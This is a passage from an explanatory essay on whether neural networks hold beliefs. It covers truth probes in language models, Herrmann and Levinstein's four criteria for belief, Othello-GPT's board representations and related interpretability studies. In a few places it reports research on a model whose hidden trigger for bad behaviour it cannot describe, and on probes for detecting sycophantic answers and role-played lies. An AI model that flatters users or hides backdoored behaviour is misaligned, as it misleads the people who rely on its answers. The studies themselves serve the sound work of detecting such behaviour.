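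Applying the method to a network trained only on chess or video would be harder, because a copy of that network would have no English to start from. Researchers would have to train a separate language model to read the network's activations, probably beginning with facts they could already state, such as where the pieces are. This training might not be enough for the model to put one of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern that a language model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to describe the trigger, even when other methods can detect it.

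## Tests for belief and their results in language models

A log of a network's beliefs is useful only if some of the network's states are beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating a state inside a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and they think that the better a state meets the criteria, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief.

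Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from choices work badly on language models. Someone who thinks P is likelier than Q would rather win a dollar if P is true than if Q is true, but a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for an observer to interpret, since they didn't plan far ahead or move about in the world. That was truer of the chatbots of 2024 than of models that now carry out long tasks on their own. But researchers can still read and change every number in an open network, which they can't do with a rat's brain. So Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or as probable to some degree, and that the model uses to generate text.

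### Probes and the missing negations

The usual tool for finding such a tag is a probe, a small separate model that reads a given fact off a network's activations. To train a truth probe, researchers run many labelled sentences through the language model, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activation at the end of each one. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then turns the total, s, into a probability:

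probability that the sentence is true = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ).

For example, a total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The probe never receives the sentence, so its correct answers must come from the activation.

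Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If a model has beliefs, their truth should be part of why it performs well. The criterion resembles the principle of charity. To measure accuracy, researchers need sentences about settled questions that people have already labelled true or false. This excludes claims such as "humans have free will" and "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins", although these are the kind of claims on which we would most like to know what a model thinks.

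A probe's accuracy on settled questions isn't enough to show that it detects truth. Most settled truths are also easy to check online and believed by most Westerners, so the probe could be detecting either of those properties instead.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes that scored well on their own test sentences, none of which contained "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even for probes that had trained on some other negated sentences. The following example uses made-up activations of two numbers each to show how that can happen.

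| Sentence | True? | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | no | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The first number is positive for true sentences and negative for false ones. The second has the same sign as the first for plain sentences but the opposite sign for sentences containing "not". A probe that adds the two numbers and counts a positive sum as "true" gets both plain sentences right and both negated sentences wrong. A probe that ignores the second number gets all four right, but someone who trained only on plain sentences would have no reason to prefer it.

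Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained on plain sentences about cities were nearly perfect on other plain sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. This problem was gone by the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't reverse accounted for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the second accounted for more.

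The old result therefore depended at least partly on where researchers looked and what they trained their probes on. A later probe by Bürger and colleagues was designed to account for negation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this probe, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, was 94% accurate on clear truths and falsehoods.

A probe might also pick up cues in the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this by training a second classifier on the words alone. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained probes on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", and tested them on sentences about what Spanish words mean in English. The probes scored 0.97 on the translations, while the words-only classifier scored 0.49, about as good as guessing, so the probes had found something more than wording. When trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested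 on "smaller than" sentences, the words-only classifier scored 0.00, presumably because a big first number makes a "larger than" sentence likely to be true and a "smaller than" sentence likely to be false. The probe for a model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.07 on the same test and seems to have relied on much the same cue. The probe for a model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.55.

### Coherent answers to the wrong question

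A coherent tag follows the rules of logic or probability, at least roughly. It should also give the same reading for different wordings of the same content, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Herrmann and Levinstein add that the tag must be rich, meaning that a method that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" must also work on the sentence that joins them with "and".

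They have three reasons for this. Theories of credence define credence on a whole algebra of propositions. A measuring technique that gives different results for the same question is unreliable. And if a model's readings differed widely between two ways of saying that one number is larger than another, we wouldn't know which belief to ascribe to it.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Collin Burns and colleagues used this constraint in 2022 to train probes without labels, mainly by requiring a sentence and its negation to get opposite readings. The probes proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased the negations.

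They think the method failed because too many ways of marking sentences true or false are coherent. In the two-cup language, for instance, we could pick any of the four situations and mark each formula by whether it is true there. All four markings are coherent, but three of them describe the wrong situation.

Early tests found that language models' own answers were often inconsistent. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Hase, Kozareva and colleagues found that small models gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% of the time on another. They also tested contrapositives. Since every viper is a snake, a model that answers that an animal is not a snake should also answer that it is not a viper. The models' answers followed this pattern 16.5% of the time.

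More recent models come closer to coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that their credences are seldom exactly coherent but usually need only modest adjustment to become so. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation. These add up to 1.1, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.85 and 0.15, so each credence has to change by only 0.05. Measuring incoherence by the size of this adjustment makes it a matter of degree, which seems right, since people aren't perfectly coherent either.

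A probe that can only output "true" or "false" also cannot show that a model has no opinion. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares probes on statements that are true, false or neither.

All these tests rely on sentences: labelled statements, statements joined by "and" or negated with "not", and pairs of paraphrases. A poor score may therefore come from the noisy mapping rather than the model's view of the world. Herrmann and Levinstein see part of this problem. They note in a footnote that most work on measuring belief in models has used natural-language sentences, and they suggest looking at how a model itself represents possibility, in a way that is "more natively propositional".

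They don't say how, but the cups example suggests one approach. Suppose a model has activations that stand for the four situations, with weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A researcher who found them could add the weights for the two situations with food on the left to get a credence of 0.5 in L. The credence in ¬L would be the sum of the other two weights, so the two credences would automatically be coherent, and paraphrase wouldn't be an issue. The hard part would be showing that the activations stand for those situations.

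### Changing one's mind

The four criteria concern a model's beliefs at one time. Herrmann and Levinstein consider adding a rule for how beliefs should change, such as conditionalization, but decide that the methods aren't ready. They point out that a model's beliefs might change either because training alters its weights or because its prompt contains new information.

These need separate tests. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues tested the weights by comparing an edited model with an ideal Bayesian. Their comparison is strong evidence that changing one stored fact in that model didn't lead to matching changes in related facts. It is weaker evidence about whether models learn sensibly, because engineers changed the weights directly instead of having the model read that somebody had studied at a different university. A person whose brain was altered directly might not adjust related beliefs very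 well either.

*LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* measures how far models depart from conditionalization when they update on evidence, and compares several methods of getting them to update. Some methods produce nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models rely on learned rules of thumb. Surprisingly, models often perform better on the task when they use the rules of thumb.

The study concludes from this that the models' probabilities are wrong to begin with. For example, suppose the agent listening for the tiger hears it on the correct side 85% of the time but believes the figure is 99%. After one sound from the left, exact conditionalization takes its credence from 0.5 to 0.99, when 0.85 would be right. An agent with the same mistaken belief that moved only to 0.9 would break the rule but end up closer to 0.85. A model that updates coherently may therefore still give inaccurate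 probabilities, and a departure from Bayes' rule isn't always a fault in practice.

### One truth direction or several

Uniformity requires the same tag, read in the same way, to work across subjects. A direction fails if it means "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about numbers. The reason for this criterion is mainly practical. We build probes to read a model's beliefs on subjects where we have no labelled sentences to train on, and a uniform tag would let us do that.

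Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their uniformity requirement departs from many accounts of belief. On Stalnaker's account, a system could track different subjects in different ways and still have beliefs about all of them. So a failure of uniformity counts against a single internal tag for truth, but not against the description reading. Uniformity wouldn't be enough to show belief either, because a measure of how plausible a sentence sounds could work equally well for cities and numbers.

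Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested uniformity on a wider range of statements than earlier work. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In the fiction set, for example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one type worked well on the others.

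The same probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model answered a science question, then changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise and asked the same question. In the second, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so they counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues conclude that directions of every degree of generality coexist, and that training a probe on one subject usually finds a mixture of them.

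The two failures are hard to interpret as results about belief. A model that gives in to a self-described mathematician may be flattering the user, but it may also have been persuaded, in which case a belief probe should not detect a lie. In the pretence, the labels are the reverse of the truth, so a probe would score near 0 if it kept tracking the truth and near 1 if it tracked what the user expected. The score of 0.55 matches neither. By contrast, the propositional probes that read LivesIn(Greg, Italy) from a model's activations stayed accurate when the prompt told the model to answer the opposite.

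Uniformity also fails when tasks differ in difficulty. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on these sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version got 0.57. The probes did well on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but a probe trained on equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three. The model's instructions also mattered, since putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact gave a truth direction almost at right angles to the original one.

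The models were small (2 to 9 billion parameters), and the study didn't check whether they could answer the counting questions when asked. If a model can't work out how many of the five cities are in Germany, it has no belief about the number for the probe to find. The changed direction is more troubling, since the model presumably has the same belief about Paris whether or not someone asks.

### Pushing the tag

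Suppose a probe accurately reads a truth tag from a model's activations, but nothing later in the model depends on that tag. The model would contain the information, as a tree's rings contain information about its age, but that wouldn't amount to belief. The use criterion therefore requires the tag to help determine the model's output in the way a belief would.

Researchers test this by changing the activations along the truth direction and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Herrmann and Levinstein describe one such experiment by Marks and Tegmark. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false, shifted the activations from the "true" side to the "false" side or the reverse, and compared the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" before and after the shift.

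This is good evidence that the model uses the direction for something, but the direction might only control which of two words the model outputs. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a result that would be harder to explain that way. A model has to say whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the change has affected its practical reasoning, even though nobody asked it what was true.

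*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models usually take back an answer when a probe finds that they represent it as incorrect, and stand by it when they represent it as correct, even when the representation is wrong. Steering the representation changes whether they take the answer back. Mistaken representations predict behaviour as well as correct ones do, as we would expect if they were beliefs.

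A language model may not use the truth direction that is most uniform across subjects. Ying and colleagues separated general truth directions from ones specific to a subject and pushed Llama-3.1-8B along each. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the ratio between the probability of the right answer and that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. If this result holds up, the model uses the specific directions rather than the general one. It may not, because the effects are small and the general direction mixed plain facts with sycophancy, while the questions were all factual.

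The use criterion also has to be combined with the others, because we don't know what else affects a model's output. A model with the goal of informing and one with the goal of deceiving would both do better with more true beliefs, but their outputs would be quite different. Many states that aren't beliefs, such as a representation of the language of the conversation, also affect what a model writes.

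### All four criteria at once

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) report the most direct test of the whole proposal so far. They trained linear probes, with controls, on language models' residual streams and individual attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers that each layer adds to, and an attention head is a component that moves information from earlier words to later ones.

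| Criterion | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Truth directions are consistent across subjects if the training data are diverse |
| Use | Steering along the probe's direction reliably changes behaviour |

The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard accounts. One such account is a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

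That conclusion seems fair for accounts of this kind, though two of the four results need care. The finding on uniformity agrees with Ying and colleagues, who also got a general direction by training on everything at once. But a probe trained on many subjects can succeed by adding together several narrower tags, in which case the uniformity comes partly from the probe. The result on coherence is the weakest, and it is also the most important for anyone who wants to write the model's beliefs as formulas. Whoever writes a formula is committed to what follows from it, so a formula tells us less about a state that is less coherent.

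*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) suggests that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. This doubt applies to nearly all of this work. Most test sentences make the two hard to distinguish because true sentences, such as those about cities, are also the ones people write.

### Truth as the standard

A state that passed all four tests might still not be a belief by the standard of Hofweber and colleagues (2024), who hold in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. A novelist's idea of what a character will say next can be accurate, coherent and useful, but it only has to fit the character, so it isn't mistaken if what the character says is false. Inconsistent beliefs are a fault because they can't all be true, but predictions of what various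 people will say can all be correct even if those people contradict each other. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others.

Pre-training, the first stage of a model's training, by itself makes fidelity to the text the standard, rather than truth. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text. If the text is by a medieval astronomer, "the sun goes round the earth" is the right continuation, and training would penalize a model that put the truth there instead.

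Herrmann and Levinstein reply to a similar argument by distinguishing what training rewards from how the model gets the reward. Evolution favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet we track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise keep a tag for truth because the tag helps it predict what careful writers say. The tag would then have the function of tracking truth, much as the bacteria's magnets have the function of pointing away from oxygen, and it would be in error whenever it marked a falsehood as true.

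We can investigate whether models have such a tag, and not only one for what the present writer would say. The role-playing study used false statements that people of some past era believed. A probe trained to separate these from statements that were false according to that era's beliefs had a direction almost at right angles to the truth probe's. The model therefore seems to have separate representations of what people of the time accepted and of whatever the truth probe detects. This supports the reply, though it doesn't remove the doubt about likelihood.

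Later training can supply other standards. When a model is trained to give answers that people rate highly, the standard is approval, which overlaps with truth but also rewards flattery. Ying and colleagues found some evidence of this. They trained probes on four of their types of truth and used them to detect sycophantic answers in two Llama models. The AUROC fell from 0.74 before this later training to 0.62 and 0.59 after it. When a program checks the answer to a sum or runs the code a model has written, the model is rewarded for being correct. Of the three standards, this comes closest to truth, but it covers only subjects where a program can check the answer, and the program grades the final answer, not the states that led to it.

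The standard may come from the model's job as well as from what training rewards. If pushing the tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model's advice worse, then the model does its job badly when that tag is wrong. In that sense the tag ought to be true, whatever the original reward was and whether or not the tag is attached to a sentence.

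## The same tests on models trained without words

A network trained only on game moves or film has no sentences to label as true or false, so Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria don't apply to it as written. We can restate them by replacing each sentence with the situation it describes.

| Criterion | Test without sentences |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A probe can tell from the activations whether a condition holds, such as a disc being on a certain square |
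| Coherence | Different routes to the same situation lead to the same readings and the same predictions |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the activations works across squares, stages of a game and related games |
| Use | Changing the recorded situation changes the network's next output as the new situation requires |

Using a game removes the noisy mapping from the test. A program that knows the rules can label every square, without anyone first having to decide what "living paycheck to paycheck" means. But someone still has to think of a condition before testing for it, which is hard with concepts like AlphaZero's that have no short description.

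The board game Othello shows what coherence now requires. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of enemy discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Suppose White starts on D4 and E5, Black starts on D5 and E4, and the players make these moves, with Black going first:

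F5, D6, C3, D3, C4

F5, D6, C4, D3, C3

In both games, the disc on D4 changes colour three times and ends up black, and the final boards are identical. The two lists of moves are like two wordings of one statement, so a network with a coherent view of the board should allow the same next moves after either.

We have to test negation and disjunction differently, because we can't show such a network the word "not" or "or". As with the two cups, we can give it evidence that leaves two possibilities open and check whether its predictions allow for both. Then we rule one out and check whether its predictions shift entirely to the other.

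### Reading the board from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each move reached it as one of 60 arbitrary codes, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. Nobody gave it the rules, the colours of the discs or the fact that there was a board. (A list of moves is still a string of symbols, so Othello-GPT is wordless only in the sense that its data never state anything about the position.)

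After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with an extra layer of their own were wrong on as few as 1.7%. These more powerful probes were wrong on about 25% of squares for an untrained network, so they weren't working out the board by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network recorded the board in a non-linear way.

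### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes can read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations if the squares are labelled correctly. The model predicts the moves of both players, and its activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. When they trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

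A calculation shows why the labels matter. Let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Let m be 1 when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent.

| To move | t | m | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | −1 | 1 | white |
| White | −1 | −1 | black |

A linear probe computes at + bm + c for some fixed a, b and c. Its totals for the two black rows add up to 2c, and so do its totals for the two white rows, so no choice of weights can put both black totals above a cut-off and both white totals below it. Multiplying t by m would give the colour, but a linear probe can't multiply them. It can identify "mine" because that depends only on m.

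A direction that means "black" on one move and "white" on the next would fail the uniformity criterion, while "mine" keeps its meaning throughout the game. The better atoms here depend on whose turn it is, much as Lewis and Stalnaker thought that some beliefs depend on the believer's own place in the situation.

### Editing the board

Herrmann and Levinstein remark that it is easier to test whether a network uses a representation of an Othello board than to run the same test for belief in general. The rules determine exactly which moves would become legal if a disc changed, so researchers can compare the network's new predictions with the right answer.

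Li and colleagues changed the network's activations until their probe gave a different state for one square. They then took the network's top predictions, as many as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On a thousand boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive, because the network can't have learned what follows such boards by seeing them in training.

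Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing one left 0.02.

A network can encode the board without using it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) could read the position even from a one-layer network, but only deeper networks used it to predict moves. The one-layer network's record of the board is therefore closer to a trace of the moves so far than to a belief.

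If Othello-GPT has beliefs about the board, they may also have parts. The usual probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with one vector for each square, one for each state, and a rule for combining them. This is Smolensky's scheme, used earlier to represent a dog chasing a cat. Their probe was 99% accurate with 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. When they replaced one square's state in the combined record, the network's predictions changed almost perfectly to match.

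This fits the idea that "mine" is the same component on every square, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe of this form with 64 numbers for each square could imitate any set of separate linear probes, whether or not they shared parts. The informative result is that 52 numbers were enough, which is not much smaller than 64. The square vectors are also arranged by row and column, which is better evidence of shared structure.

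### Many small rules

Jennifer Lin and colleagues, in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), found that Othello-GPT works out the board using many rules that each cover a few squares. One rule applies when a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes misfires, and later layers have to correct the result. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network also has a compact general method, but their best guess was that it doesn't.

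In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automatically wrote such rules as formulas by fitting a small decision tree to each of the 2,048 units in one part of layer 5. Each tree predicts its unit's activity from the state of the board, and for 913 units the tree explained at least 70% of the variation. Each tree translates into a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a few conditions joined by "and", for example that one square is empty, the next holds the opponent's piece and the one after that holds the player's own.

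The researchers then switched off the units whose formulas matched one pattern that makes a move legal. Excluding the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the formulas pick out units with roughly the right function, though the network can usually reach the answer in other ways. The "or" in a formula is part of the researchers' description of when a unit is active, so it doesn't follow that any unit means "or".

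A model that works out the board with a bag of rules can still have beliefs about where the discs are, provided the resulting state is accurate and guides the output. Many human beliefs also come from a mess of shortcuts. Two replies to the 2024 report seem right as far as they go. One commenter pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a long series of local checks to someone watching the processor. Another noted that a transformer can't look up its own finished board from the previous move while working out the present one, so with eight layers and up to 60 moves, it could hardly update the board move by move.

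The shortcuts do make errors likelier in unusual positions, and in some positions they may bypass the board altogether. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues found that the network sometimes settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Late in the game most empty squares are legal anyway, so a simpler method might do. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. (The much lower figure of 0.01% counts only its first choice.)

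### Two boards at once

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, come close to testing disjunction without words. They trained networks on a mixture of two games without labelling which was which. One was ordinary Othello, and in the other, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. If Black traps three white discs, all three turn black in the ordinary game, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip. Many lists of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards.

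After such a list, an ideal predictor should divide its probability between the games. Suppose that the two games are equally likely, that eight moves are legal on the first board and ten on the second, and that seven of these are legal on both. Each game spreads its half evenly over its own legal moves, so the probabilities are:

- 0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.1125 for each of the seven shared moves
- 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.0625 for the one move legal only in ordinary Othello
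- 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 for each of the three moves legal only in NoMidFlip.

The mixed networks' predictions were very close to the ideal ones. Probes could recover the squares on which the two boards differed, though less well as the game went on. From layer 5 onwards, another probe could read how likely each game was, with about 90% accuracy. When a move was legal only in ordinary Othello, the reading for NoMidFlip usually dropped to zero, though less reliably in long games. Chawla and colleagues also found a small circuit that controls the choice between the games. Before any move had settled which game it was, they measured the probability given to moves legal in exactly one of the games. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability was 0.48. Pushing the circuit one way raised the share to 0.68, and the other way cut it to 0.01.

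We can therefore describe this network's belief as "the middle disc is black or the game is NoMidFlip", and say that it drops the second possibility when a move excludes it. Like the parrot that may have imagined whole scenes, the network could do this by representing two boards, each with a weight, without a symbol for "or" or "not".

A third game, DelFlank, removes trapped discs from the board. The network mostly represented only the ordinary board. On lists of moves legal in both games, the probe for DelFlank's board was about 67% accurate, against 99% for the ordinary one. This is weak evidence that the network fails to keep possibilities open, because even an ideal predictor would have given DelFlank almost no probability. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 10.

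The same experiments test uniformity. A probe trained on one game could edit the board of another nearly as well as that game's own probe. Another network was trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and Othello with its move codes scrambled. The probe directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical. A single rotation at each layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated to fit each other. The network had learned the same geometry for the board under two different vocabularies.

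### Probabilities of hidden states

The moves in an Othello game determine the board, so most of this evidence concerns plain belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for credences in transformers they trained on symbols from processes with hidden states (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). An ideal observer who knew how a process works would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. The agent listening for the tiger does the same, but here the state may also change between observations.

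Suppose there are three hidden states and three letters. Each state produces its own letter 85% of the time and each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. Between letters, the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.05. The observer starts with a credence of one third in each state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
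| After the letter A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After allowing for a change of state | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| After the letter B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The three credences always add up to 1, so we can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Longer strings of letters produce more points, and for a process of this kind the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the observer's credences, and the same fractal appeared, emerging gradually during training. When they shuffled which credences went with which string, the pattern collapsed.

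The pattern might reflect only the probabilities of the next letter, which are all the network needs. A second process separates these from the observer's full credences. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. After seeing the first bit, an observer should give even odds for the second, whatever the first was, but should still remember the first because it helps determine the third. Across all pairs of the observer's states, the distances between the network's activations closely matched the distances between the full credences (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and matched the distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). The information about the full credences was spread over several layers, and the last layer alone didn't contain it.

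This is something like the "natively propositional" representation that Herrmann and Levinstein thought researchers should look for. Its contents are hidden states, not sentences, so the credences we get by adding up the readings are automatically coherent, as in the cups example.

Later work makes the accuracy result look less impressive. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on other hidden processes and could read the ideal observer's credences about as well from untrained copies as from the trained networks. A record of the last four symbols worked as well or better. Probes can succeed on untrained networks because these networks preserve much of their recent input and the probe can do some of the calculation. The objection is weaker for Shai and colleagues' networks, in which the pattern improved with training, but it shows that a probe's success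 means little without a comparison to untrained networks.

The better question is whether the network uses the credences, which Shai and colleagues hadn't tested. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, took their network and tried to steer it. The directions found by an ordinary linear probe were almost useless for this, although that probe read the credences best. The reason lies in how such a probe sets its weights. For each independent direction in the activations,

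weight = covariance with the credence ÷ (variance of the direction + penalty),

and an ordinary probe has no penalty. Take a direction with variance 10 and covariance 0.5, and another that hardly varies, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.05 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights become about 0.05 and 0.01.

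With a suitable penalty, the probe read the credences less accurately but worked well for steering the network. After an edit, the average squared error in the next-letter probabilities was 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe. A method that searched directly for directions with the right effect did only slightly better. So this network does use its credences, and anyone who had tested only the ordinary probe would have concluded the opposite. The same mistake could affect some of the negative results on truth directions in language models.

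*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that when a process has several independent hidden parts, networks keep the credences about each part in a separate region of the activations, at right angles to the others. For three independent parts with three states each, this takes six numbers instead of the 26 needed for all 27 combinations. An observer could then write a short description, with separate atoms for each part. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies a simpler case, in which an ideal learner needs only one running total of the evidence for each hidden cause.

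### Surprise at impossible films

Video is a harder case than games and letter puzzles, which are much simpler. In *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos* (2025), Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learned by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts an abstract summary of the hidden parts rather than their pixels, and it learned to make these summaries during the same training.

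The researchers borrowed their method from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. As a film plays, V-JEPA predicts the summary of the next few frames. The researchers treat the distance between this prediction and the summary of the frames that actually follow as surprise. The network passes a trial if its surprise is greater for an impossible film than for a matching possible one.

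The films in IntPhys, one of the test sets, come in groups of four to keep models from using shortcuts. For example, a screen might rise in front of a ball and then fall.

| Before the screen rises | After it falls | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| ball | ball | yes |
| no ball | no ball | yes |
| ball | no ball | no |
| no ball | ball | no |

Each kind of beginning and each kind of ending occurs once in a possible film and once in an impossible one, so a network would not score higher just by rating missing balls as surprising. The last row also tests something like negation, since the ball can surprise a network only if the network had somehow registered that nothing was behind the screen.

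V-JEPA picked out the impossible film 98% of the time on IntPhys. On InfLevel, a set of films of real objects, it scored 62%, where guessing gives 50%. Networks that predicted pixels and models that answered in words were closer to chance on these tests. Training on one week of video was enough to beat chance.

The high score didn't carry over to harder films. Later in 2025, Florian Bordes, Garrido and colleagues released IntPhys 2, which uses more complex and varied scenes to test whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. Most of the models they tested scored about 50%, while people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA may have a real but fragile grasp of hidden objects, as a small child does, or it may have learned regularities that are enough only for simple scenes. A surprise score can't distinguish these possibilities, because it is a single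 number that doesn't show what the network predicted. If researchers can find the activations that represent the hidden ball, editing them would help decide between the two explanations.

### Streets that can't exist

The most serious evidence against these models having a coherent view of the world comes from testing them on different routes to the same situation. Keyon Vafa and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The transformers nearly always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could usually recover the taxi's current position.

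The researchers then found that the networks often allowed different continuations for two journeys that had reached the same junction and had the same destination. When they reconstructed a street map to fit a network's directions, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. This incoherence made detours harder to handle. When a network trained on the shortest routes was forced to take another legal turn at just 1% of steps, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

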